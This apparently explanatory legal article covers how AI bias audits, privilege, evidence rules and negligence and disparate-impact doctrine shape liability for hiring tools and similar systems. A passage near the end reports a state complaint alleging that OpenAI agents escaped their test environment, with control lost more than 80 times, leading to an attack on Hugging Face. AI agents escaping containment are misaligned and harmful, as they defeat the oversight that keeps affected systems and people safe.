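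Accounts of the order differ over the raw data. A summary of an article by Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, describes Workday as producing the historical data behind its audits. Houston Harbaugh and Maatman and colleagues say the court denied access to the testing data, code and results. All three accounts agree that raw facts are not privileged. A lawyer's selection of 3,000 applicants might therefore be privileged even if the employer's ordinary records of those applicants are not.

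### What the applicants received

Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce contractor-compliance documents and its EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by race, sex and type of job. An EEO-1 report is a poor substitute for a bias test because it covers the people a company employs, not those its software ranked low, and doesn't give their ages.

Judge Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain it from them on demand. Workday's standard contract let it disclose the data if the law required, but a customer could ask a court to stop it. Maatman and colleagues note that some employers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work together to resolve this. The request for applicants' names was moot because the plaintiffs had said elsewhere that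 they didn't need the names.

In June the applicants asked the district judge, Rita Lin, to overrule the order. A district judge reviews such rulings only for clear error or a mistake of law. On June 24 she called Judge Beeler's decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", so the privilege ruling stood. But she also asked whether Workday might possess the customer data because it sits on Workday's servers, even if Workday has no right to demand it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court answered no in July. The data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing.

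These rulings may affect whether the applicants can sue as a class. On November 10, Workday opposed their request to do so and asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery doesn't contain it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

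If Workday is right about the data, the applicants lack the evidence that employers' records or a bias test might have supplied. They could still get applicant data from each employer separately, but Workday counts 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature among those named in the applicants' declarations alone. The claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent raises separate questions about who is responsible.

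### A good test can't stay secret and prove care

Suppose the employer's lawyers direct two tests of version 2.1. The February test gives an impact ratio of 0.91 and the March test gives 0.74. If the employer withholds both tests as privileged, it keeps the bad March result from the applicant but can't show the jury the good February one. If it uses the February test to show that it took care, it gives up the privilege over that test and probably the March test too. Under Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material in a federal case can also lose the privilege over other material on the same subject if fairness requires considering them together.

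Telling the jury only that it tested would help the employer little under California's employment rules, and could lead the judge to order the tests produced. Workday's fact sheet was harmless because Workday had not relied on the tests in court. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies never to use a favourable conclusion in their defence unless they are willing to produce the data.

Test results produced for a regulator can be hard to keep from an opponent in court. New York City requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit, which both the employer and the applicant can use in court. Submitting results privately can also expose them. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else.

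Involving a lawyer late, or in name only, doesn't protect records from disclosure. Favro contrasts the Workday ruling with two cases about AI-generated documents. In *United States v. Heppner*, the court found no privilege in 31 documents that a criminal defendant had created with the chatbot Claude. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as a business record despite a lawyer's apparent involvement. If a manager asks a chatbot whether version 2.2 is discriminating, the applicant may be able to use the exchange as evidence.

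### Running two testing programmes

Law firms that represent employers increasingly recommend two separate audit programmes. Lauren Hicks, a partner at Ogletree Deakins, advises employers to run routine audits under lawyers' direction and to carry out narrower regulatory audits separately. In its written guidance, the firm recommends that a company start with the privileged assessment, agree on corrective action, and then prepare any public summary as a separate project.

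| | Privileged programme | Open programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | Lawyers, who choose the data and comparisons | HR, or the team that runs the tool |
| Written purpose | To get legal advice about possible claims | To run the tool properly and comply with regulations |
| Who sees the results | The lawyers and the few people who need their advice | Managers, the vendor, regulators and sometimes the public |
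| Use in a lawsuit | Neither side can use the results unless the company waives privilege | Either side can use them |

The arrangement is lawful but fragile. A quarterly test looks like ordinary business, and Houston Harbaugh warns that rules encouraging routine audits will make it easier for claimants to argue that it is. Hicks also wants each bias audit paired with a check of whether the tool does what the company is paying for, which is plainly a business question even when a lawyer is in charge of it.

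The privilege also restricts who can learn about a fault. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) cautions that sharing a privileged audit with all the senior executives, or with an outside AI vendor, can destroy the privilege. The warning about executives seems overdone, since a company can normally pass legal advice to managers who need to act on it. The risk with vendors is a serious practical problem. If the employer's lawyers discover that version 2.2 penalises career gaps, only the vendor can correct it, and the employer has to explain the fault without handing over the analysis.

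A repair also creates records. Version 2.3 has a release date, a list of changes and an entry in the employer's log, none of which is privileged. The applicant's lawyer can ask why the employer suspended the ranking on August 5. If the only full explanation is in the lawyers' file, the employer must either give an incomplete answer or disclose the file.

The two programmes may also produce different results. Suppose the lawyers calculate an impact ratio of 0.63 for July, and someone who knows this approves publication of the open programme's figure of 0.83 for the year. Both figures could be correct, but if the company used its lawyers' work to mislead regulators or applicants, a court could set aside the privilege under the crime-fraud exception.

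Lawyers sometimes claim a second protection, for work they prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Favro suggests claiming it for technical data from tests of this kind. But a company that claims it for work done in March is saying it already expected a lawsuit then, so it will struggle to argue that its duty to preserve evidence began only in September.

HR Law Watch draws a more defensible line between privileged and unprivileged work than Ogletree Deakins does. It would treat deploying and monitoring the tool as operational work and keep only the analysis of legal risk privileged, because a company that claims privilege over everything may lose credibility with the judge. For the résumé ranker, the lawyers' memo on whether the gap is unlawful would be privileged, but the monthly figures, alerts and retests would not. An employer that hopes to prove it took care needs to keep most of its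 testing unprivileged, including unfavourable results.

### Does privilege encourage testing or hide it?

Supporters of the privilege argue that a company will look harder for faults if the results can't be used against it. Hicks says the privilege "encourages candid assessments, faster remediation". She has an interest in that conclusion because her firm sells privileged audits, but the incentive she describes is real. An employer's lawyer who expects every result to reach a claimant may advise against testing the most suspect part of a tool, and a fault there would go unnoticed.

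Opponents reply that the people harmed lose some of the most useful evidence. A rejected applicant knows about only one rejection, while the vendor may have tested the tool on thousands of people, using a copy of the model that no outsider can run. Employers lose too, since, as Strydom points out, a vendor's customers can't count on its testing to defend their own decisions. HiredScore states on its website that it "routinely conducts bias audits" and is proud to be transparent about them. If a company can advertise its tests and then withhold them, the public can't check its claims.

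Nobody has good evidence on how much testing would stop without the privilege, and companies have other reasons to test, such as avoiding claims and keeping customers. The same appeals court reasoned similarly in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), when it refused to create a privilege for a company's routine safety reviews. The case for secrecy is even weaker in California, because an employer that doesn't test may have to explain why.

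Credit law offers a compromise. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender keep certain tests of itself for discrimination privileged, but only if it takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation. It loses the privilege if it uses the results in its defence. The privilege covers tests that generate new information, such as sending in fictitious borrowers, but not an analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring would protect the test with invented names and leave the impact ratios from real applicants open to discovery. It would benefit the employer that suspended version 2.2, but not one that saw the same result and took no action. Workday's privilege, by contrast, doesn't depend on how it responded to its results.

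### Authentication and hearsay

Before a court admits a record produced in discovery, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Under two federal rules in force since 2017, the party often does not need to call a technician as a witness to do this. Both rules require advance notice so that the other side can inspect and challenge the record.

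| Rule | What a qualified person certifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | An electronic system generated the record, and the system produces accurate results | The logging program recorded the July ranking automatically, and weekly checks found it accurate |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original, usually because their hashes are identical | The exported log has the same SHA-256 hash as the log on the server |

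A certificate settles little about the contents, because a perfect copy repeats any mistake in the original, and the applicant could still dispute it.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A score the ranker produces automatically is usually not hearsay, because no person stated it. A recruiter's note that she "read the whole list" is hearsay if the employer offers it to prove that she did.

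The employer may still be able to use the note under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record at or near the time of the event, the business must have kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been a regular practice. A custodian can establish these points in court or by certificate. The judge can exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

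The employer's best records are the routine ones that its staff would have made even without a complaint. An approval that the manager enters on the day for every new version should qualify as a business record, but a long account of the July ranking that the manager writes in October, after the complaint, probably won't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains.

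The applicant has an easier task because, under Rule 801(d)(2), an employee's statement about matters within the job is not hearsay when the opponent offers it against the employer. Her lawyer can use this rule to introduce the manager's email admitting that version 2.2 looked bad, but the employer can't use it to introduce the manager's email saying that the version looked fine.

The spring audit report is harder to classify because the outside firm wrote it once, for a fee, and it contains expert opinions. To prove that version 2.1 treated the groups fairly, the employer will probably have to call the auditor as an expert witness, so that the applicant's lawyer can ask about the 400 people whose group was unknown. The report is easier to use as evidence of what the auditor told the employer in May, because that use doesn't depend on whether the auditor was right.

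### Proposed Rule 707

Expert testimony must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. A party might try to avoid these requirements by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives an example from the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

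Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* would apply the standards for expert opinion to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if it came from a human witness. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply to the résumé ranker's log only when a party relies on the tool's judgement. If the employer offered the applicant's score of 64 to prove that she was less suited to the job, it would have to show that the judgement was reliable. The applicant would not have to show this if she offered the score to explain why she appeared on the second page, because she would only be proving what the tool did.

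The rule isn't in force. The committee approved it for public comment in May 2025 but decided a year later not to advance it, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). It planned a small conference for the fall of 2026 to gather more views. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, since judges can already apply the rules on expert testimony to computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

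The committee's work has also raised doubts about Rule 901(b)(9), the older rule that lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system that produced it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo to the committee on the complaint that this rule confuses a record's authenticity with its reliability. The memo warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence. For now, an employer that wants to use its logs at trial should be ready to show that they are genuine and that the system that produced them works.

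## How audit records affect findings of fault

A thorough test can win a negligence case, but the same test may help an employer very little against a disparate-impact claim.

### Negligence, element by element

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. A rejected job applicant usually cannot show a duty of care, because courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) lists employment among the uses of AI that tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) does not regulate. Negligence matters more when a tool can injure people. Suppose a hospital uses a tool much like the résumé ranker to decide which discharged patients a nurse calls first.

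A hospital is liable only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen. Claimants need to show that it should have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact event. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects them to point to well-known categories of AI risk, such as bias, data drift and overreliance. A risk assessment that mentions the category makes foreseeability easy to show, and so does an earlier complaint.

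The standard of care is what a reasonable hospital would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula: leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose testing each update costs $5,000. One update in 50 has a fault that delays urgent calls and does $1 million of harm on average, and the test catches four in five of these faults. Each test then prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $16,000, of expected harm. That is more than the test costs, so skipping it is careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers argue about the same quantities, and records supply them. A hospital with no incident log will struggle to argue that faulty updates were rare.

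To prove a breach, the claimant compares the hospital's conduct with that standard, and she will look at the hospital's own rules. Och, who works for the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that claimants may cite internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard. If hospital policy requires a test within a week of every update and the log has no test for June, the claimant has strong evidence of a breach. It isn't conclusive, since an organisation can set itself stricter rules than the law requires. Och advises companies to write realistic policies and follow them.

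A claim may fail on causation even when the records are perfect. The rejected job applicant ranked 31st in July, and the first page held 25 names. Suppose the analyst runs the same 90 résumés through version 2.1 and it ranks her 22nd. That is good evidence that the update kept her off the first page. But the recruiter contacted only eight of the 25 people on that page, so she would have had only about a one-in-three chance of a call even if she had been on it. A negligence claimant normally has to show that, without the negligence, she would more likely than not have avoided the harm. A patient whom the tool ranked too low would have the same difficulty if an earlier call would probably not have helped.

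The nurse's part in the decision also matters. Och expects some courts to hold that a person who relies too heavily on a tool breaks the chain of causation, and others to treat such reliance as foreseeable. A log showing what the nurse saw and whether she could have seen more would help both sides.

### Industry custom as evidence of care

The hospital might reply that other hospitals don't test their updates either. The usual answer comes from a 1932 appeal decision about two tugs. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces the facts and reasoning of that decision. In March 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio reports had warned of worsening weather, and other tows had taken shelter. Both tugs had radio sets, but the sets belonged to the crews and were not working.

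Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Hand's court still held the tugs liable, because a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. It wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The court also found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios, so its remarks about custom went further than the case required, but later courts have followed them.

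Following industry custom is evidence of care, and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. Courts treat voluntary standards similarly. If a hospital holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the claimant will ask whether anything in that standard would have caught the fault in its software. The main exception is medical malpractice, where many states judge doctors by accepted practice. That may protect the doctor who treated the patient, but not necessarily the hospital that chose the software and never tested it.

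Some organisations monitor their AI systems, but many don't, and basic monitoring is cheap. Radios were at about the same stage in 1928. A monitoring program that stopped running in April closely resembles the broken radio.

### Errors that a user could not have spotted

Selbst argues that decision-assistance tools create four difficulties for negligence law. Users can't predict the tools' errors. People have limited attention and judgement when they work with machines. AI adds security weaknesses to decisions that were previously made without software. The injuries it causes may fall unevenly on different groups.

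Prediction poses the most serious difficulty. Suppose a tool recommends a personalised treatment and the patient gets worse. Nobody can know whether she would have done better on another treatment. If her doctor could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one, it is hard to call him careless for following it. A court could still examine the decision to adopt the tool. But if adopting it was reasonable because it reduces injuries overall, Selbst fears that the people it injures will regularly recover nothing.

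Records can make some of these errors foreseeable. Selbst discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma sought help sooner and received emergency treatment. The researchers could see the pattern because they had built the model to be interpretable. A doctor who had that information might be negligent if he relied on the rating. But interpretability helps only when an expert can make sense of the pattern. Selbst writes that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

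A log of errors can help in judging fault even when nobody understands what caused them. Recruiters had no particular reason to distrust version 2.1's reading of photographed résumés until a test report showed that it misread 21 in 100. Relying on such a reading without checking it is now much harder to defend. Selbst mentions a similar process at Duke's hospitals, where staff gradually developed a sense of how to use a tool for detecting sepsis.

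Selbst doubts that this will happen widely without legislation, because companies keep their errors secret, tools behave differently with local data, and the technology changes faster than case law. Published audits would reduce the secrecy but wouldn't make one hospital's results apply to another.

Selbst's 2020 article assumes that each tool has one purpose. His example is AlphaGo, which made a baffling move in Go but would not call in a bomb threat to avoid losing. He thought unexpected categories of harm might become a problem if AI became more autonomous and multifunctional, as agents now are. Paradoxically, he added, more of what a system does may count as foreseeable if people know it could do anything. A claimant is likely to make that argument against a developer that publishes warnings about its own agents.

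### Why good faith does not defeat disparate impact

Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests, which excluded far more black than white workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that good intent did not excuse requirements with no proven connection to the job. Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, now sets out the steps of such a claim.

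| Step | Who must prove it | What the records can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant | Selection rates by group, and a comparison of versions |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Evidence that what the tool rewards predicts success in this job |
| A less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose, and the employer refuses to adopt it | The applicant | Rejected designs, vendor correspondence and results for later versions |

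None of these steps depends on whether the employer tested. An employer cannot defend itself by showing that a careful audit missed the fault, or that the final results were balanced across groups. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state's written test disproportionately screened out black employees, but the state later promoted enough black candidates to even out the result. The Supreme Court still allowed the people who had failed the test to sue.

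Audit records help most at the second step, but only if somebody tested whether the ranking predicted good work. The spring audit only compared groups. Suppose the employer now checks 400 past customer-support hires. Of the 100 with a career gap, 78 stayed for a year, as did 240 of the other 300. The rates are 78% and 80%, so a heavy penalty for career gaps would be hard to justify by the need to keep staff. If only 50 of the 100 had stayed, the argument for the penalty would be much better, though the data would still leave out applicants the employer rejected.

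The vendor's development files may contain the alternative the applicant needs at the third step. The vendor might have tried ten ways of scoring career gaps while building version 2.2. If one predicted job performance equally well and had an impact ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.62, it would be a strong option for that alternative. The applicant would still need to show that the employer refused to adopt it, which is difficult if the vendor never mentioned it. An employer that received the comparison and chose the version with the lower ratio is in a much weaker position.

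Knowledge matters less in a disparate-impact claim than in negligence. Under Title VII, a court can order back pay or a change of practice for disparate impact alone, but the applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination to get compensatory or punitive damages. An ignored alert is relevant to intent but doesn't establish it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of a harmful effect on a group from acting in spite of it.

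### Changing a process because of its racial results

An employer that discovers a disparity can also break the law in how it responds. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued.

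In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The city had discarded the exam results because of race, which was itself discrimination unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would lose a disparate-impact case. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

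The exam records undermined the city's defence. A consultant had interviewed firefighters, ridden along with them and analysed the jobs before writing the questions. The consultant's contract provided for a technical report on the exams, but city officials never asked for it. The majority concluded that the city had ignored evidence that the exams were valid.

The employer with the résumé ranker should record a reason for changing version 2.2 that goes beyond the impact ratio, such as "The penalty for career gaps does not predict who stays, and it lowers group B's rate," rather than "Keep adjusting the model until group B reaches 0.8." Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, so adding points for every member of group B would be unlawful.

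In *Ricci*, the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Correcting the tool for future applicants is therefore safer than cancelling a ranking on which people already rely. If the employer reranks July's applicants, it can reduce the risk by contacting additional people without withdrawing interviews from anyone on the original first page. Courts have not settled exactly how *Ricci* applies to a retrained model.

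### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In response to President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the EEOC began closing workers' complaints that rested only on this theory in September 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office argued that the guidelines pressured employers to make decisions based on race.

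The Education Department followed in July by withdrawing its own disparate impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had renounced disparate impact cases. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent the White House a nearly final proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

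Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and it remains law. Courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, and applicants and state authorities can still sue. But federal investigators are now less likely to collect evidence for an applicant, so the employer's own logs matter more.

If courts adopted the opinion, such claims would be harder to win. Courts would presume that hiring practices are job-related, demand stronger proof that the challenged practice caused the gap, and limit liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The employer's response to a bad result would then matter more than it does now. A prompt repair would be evidence against a discriminatory motive, while an alert that the employer set aside without explanation could be some of the applicant's strongest evidence.

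### Laws that give testing legal weight

A few states have decided for themselves what testing should be worth.

| Law | Effect of testing | Who can use the law against a company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment rules | Testing, or the lack of it, is evidence for either side | Applicants and the state | In force since October 2025 |
| Texas's AI act | A defence for a company that discovers its own violation by testing | The attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
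| Colorado's 2024 AI act | A presumption of reasonable care for a company that met the act's requirements | The attorney general | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |

California's approach is the most flexible because its rules set no score that guarantees an employer will win. An employer with one poor test from two years ago can't claim automatic protection, and employers can't predict how much weight a judge will give a good test.

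The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, such as hiring people to attack its own system, or through an internal review, provided for the latter that it substantially follows guidance from NIST or another recognised framework. The defence fits this offence poorly, because few companies that intend to discriminate will learn of that intent from a test. It also does not apply to claims under Title VII.

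Colorado's 2024 act would have required vendors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would have created a rebuttable presumption that a deployer had used reasonable care if the deployer ran a risk-management programme, completed impact assessments, reviewed its system every year and gave the required notices. The attorney general would then have had to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the deployer had not responded to an alert.

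Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and instead requires notices and explanations for people affected. Complying with the new law is not a defence to liability under other laws. Colorado employers will therefore have to keep records showing that they complied, but those records will not create a legal presumption in their favour.

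Careful employers lose less than it sounds, because the presumption would have applied only in the attorney general's cases, not in an applicant's discrimination lawsuit. It could also have led companies to concentrate on completing the required documents. California's rules give employers a better reason to look for faults and correct them, because they weigh a test's quality and the response to it.

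### Four records of the same fault

Suppose version 2.2 goes live on June 9 with an unjustified penalty for career gaps that keeps about 11 members of group B off the first page each month. Four employers use this version, and each has a different audit record.

- The first employer never tests the tool.
- The second runs 90 old résumés through version 2.2 on June 8. The impact ratio is 0.89, and the employer never measures it again.
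- The third gets an alert on August 3, suspends the ranking on August 5, finds the cause and retests the corrected version.
- The fourth gets the same alert. A manager writes "reviewed, no action", and version 2.2 stays in use until the end of October.

The negligence column below assumes that a court lets the claim go ahead. The same reasoning would apply to a claim about the hospital's tool, which a court is much more likely to allow.

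| Record | Negligence | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | Weak for the employer: bias in hiring tools is a well-known risk, and a test was cheap | No defence, and probably no evidence that the ranking is job-related |
| Testing only before release | Some evidence of care in June, which loses value every month | The clean result does not outweigh real outcomes |
| Alert investigated and fixed | The best record, especially for harm before the alert | Possible liability for June 9 to August 5, but fewer people affected |
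| Alert seen and shelved | The worst record for people whom the tool ranked after August 3 | Evidence of the disparity, and perhaps of a refusal to adopt an alternative |

The first employer can argue that nobody has proved a test would have found the fault. That argument fails if somebody later runs the 3,000 résumés from the spring audit through version 2.2 and finds an impact ratio of 0.62, which would show that the fault was detectable in June. An applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim can do so without proving that a test would have found the fault, but she needs the applicant data, which California requires employers to keep.

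The second employer's defence depends on the quality of its test. The test used only 30 résumés from group B, and if two fewer of them had reached the first page, the tool would have failed the four-fifths rule. A jury might accept that test as a reasonable check before a trial period, but it is less likely to accept five months of use without another check.

An applicant whom the third employer ranked in July can still claim disparate impact, because the repair came too late for her. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents her from using the repair to prove negligence, so that people aren't afraid to make things safer. The rule usually doesn't cover the investigation that came before the repair. Version 2.3 might also be evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed all along, but the employer adopted it instead of refusing it. By suspending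 the tool promptly, the third employer also avoided keeping about 30 members of group B off the first page, the number that the fourth employer's tool kept off between August and the end of October.

The date of the alert matters most for the fourth employer. The manager's note can't have caused harm in July, so it adds little to a negligence claim by an applicant ranked that month. An applicant ranked in September can show that the employer had a warning, had time to act and left the tool running. If she can also show that the manager understood the danger, she might seek punitive damages in negligence.

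### Enforcement over missing tests and monitoring

Regulators have already built cases on gaps in testing. In December 2023 the FTC (2023) filed a complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the technology's accuracy, which the contract expressly disclaimed, and never measured during a pilot how often the system flagged the wrong person. An internal presentation supporting the programme's expansion listed only one risk: media attention and customer acceptance.

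The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's monitoring was also poor. Company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. One image from a store in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for less than 3% of these, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of another false match. The FTC called such risks "reasonably foreseeable", partly because Rite Aid had told its staff to call the police in response to some alerts.

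Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC announced a five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance. Part of the case is now outdated, because the complaint alleged greater harm to black, Asian and Latino customers and the agency has since given up disparate-impact discrimination claims. But failing to test a system that could send the police after innocent people would be just as serious if every group had suffered equally.

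Massachusetts brought a similar case under state law against Earnest, a student-loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's July 2025 settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that Earnest never tested its lending models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly penalised black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest's policy also required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer allegedly never received any. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

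The settlement alleges that every use of the default rate was itself a violation. A test would not have made that variable lawful, though it might have persuaded Earnest to remove it earlier. The law firm Hudson Cook reads the case more narrowly, as an objection to the missing tests and not to the use of public default data.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the variable and keep records much like the audit trail described earlier. It must test its lending models every year and after events such as an update or a credible employee complaint. It must also list the dates each model was in use and keep documentation of each decision for four years. Another law firm, Paul Hastings, treats the settlement as a sign that disparate impact survives despite the federal retreat.

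The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, failed to follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. It also cites OpenAI's years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger.

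The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it is isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring.

These are allegations, and the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, but the parties would dispute foreseeability much as they would in a negligence case. The state will argue that OpenAI should have acted on any warnings in the monitoring records from before the attack or, if there were none, that the monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI's best answer would be evidence that its monitoring was reasonable for the risks it knew about and that the signs were unclear at the time.

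### Directors' duty to monitor

Directors can face a separate claim if they ignore a serious risk to the company. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware decision that the state's Supreme Court later adopted, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board. They also breach it if they set one up but consciously fail to oversee it. Shareholders usually bring the claim on the company's behalf, and the company receives any damages.

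Such claims rarely succeed, because the shareholders have to prove bad faith. A flawed reporting system or an unwise decision isn't enough. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety, and its minutes contained no regular discussion of the subject, even though managers had received reports of contamination.

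A single shelved alert about a résumé ranker would almost certainly not meet this standard at a large retailer, whose directors may never have heard of the tool. The claim is more plausible against directors of a company whose main product ranks job applicants, or of a frontier developer that has repeatedly lost control of its agents. Those directors should make sure the minutes record which figures the board receives, who answers its questions and what happens afterwards, because a short entry about a real discussion is better evidence than a long presentation that nobody discussed.

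### Does liability reward not looking?

If a test result can prove that a company knew about a risk, the company has a reason not to test. The usual reply is that ignorance of a foreseeable risk is itself a breach. For example, a driver who wasn't watching the road can't defend himself by saying he didn't see the pedestrian.

This reply is right about the law but incomplete about incentives, as the hospital's figures show. Its $5,000 test prevents $16,000 of expected harm. But the hospital pays for that harm only if patients discover the fault and prove their case. If they succeed with probability $q$, testing saves the hospital $16,000 × $q$ in expected damages. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore test only if

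$$q > \frac{5{,}000}{16{,}000} \approx 31\%$$

A patient who never learns that a tool delayed her call won't sue, so the true figure could easily be lower. Most hospitals also care about their patients and their reputation, but lawsuits can't enforce everything the law requires.

Rules on records can narrow the protection an employer gets from ignorance. Notices tell people that a tool was involved, and mandatory logs give them something to examine. Both raise $q$, as do rules like California's. In a disparate-impact claim, ignorance gives an employer less protection to begin with, because the applicant does not have to prove what the employer knew.

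A company benefits most from not knowing about a danger where the law punishes a guilty state of mind. Punitive damages in negligence cases generally require something like conscious disregard of a danger, so a company that never tested its algorithm may avoid them. *Caremark* partly removes this advantage for directors, because making no effort to learn about a central risk can itself be bad faith.

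The objection also has force for risks that nobody would expect. Suppose an engineer discovers that the résumé ranker gives lower scores to résumés with a page layout that one college recommends to its students. The employer probably wasn't negligent before this, because few careful people would have looked. Once the engineer reports it, the employer has to respond, and its lawyer may wish the engineer hadn't looked. A defence for faults that a company finds and promptly fixes would make companies less reluctant to look. Texas's defence covers faults that a company finds by testing, but only in cases brought under the state's AI act.

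## How audit records affect liability without fault

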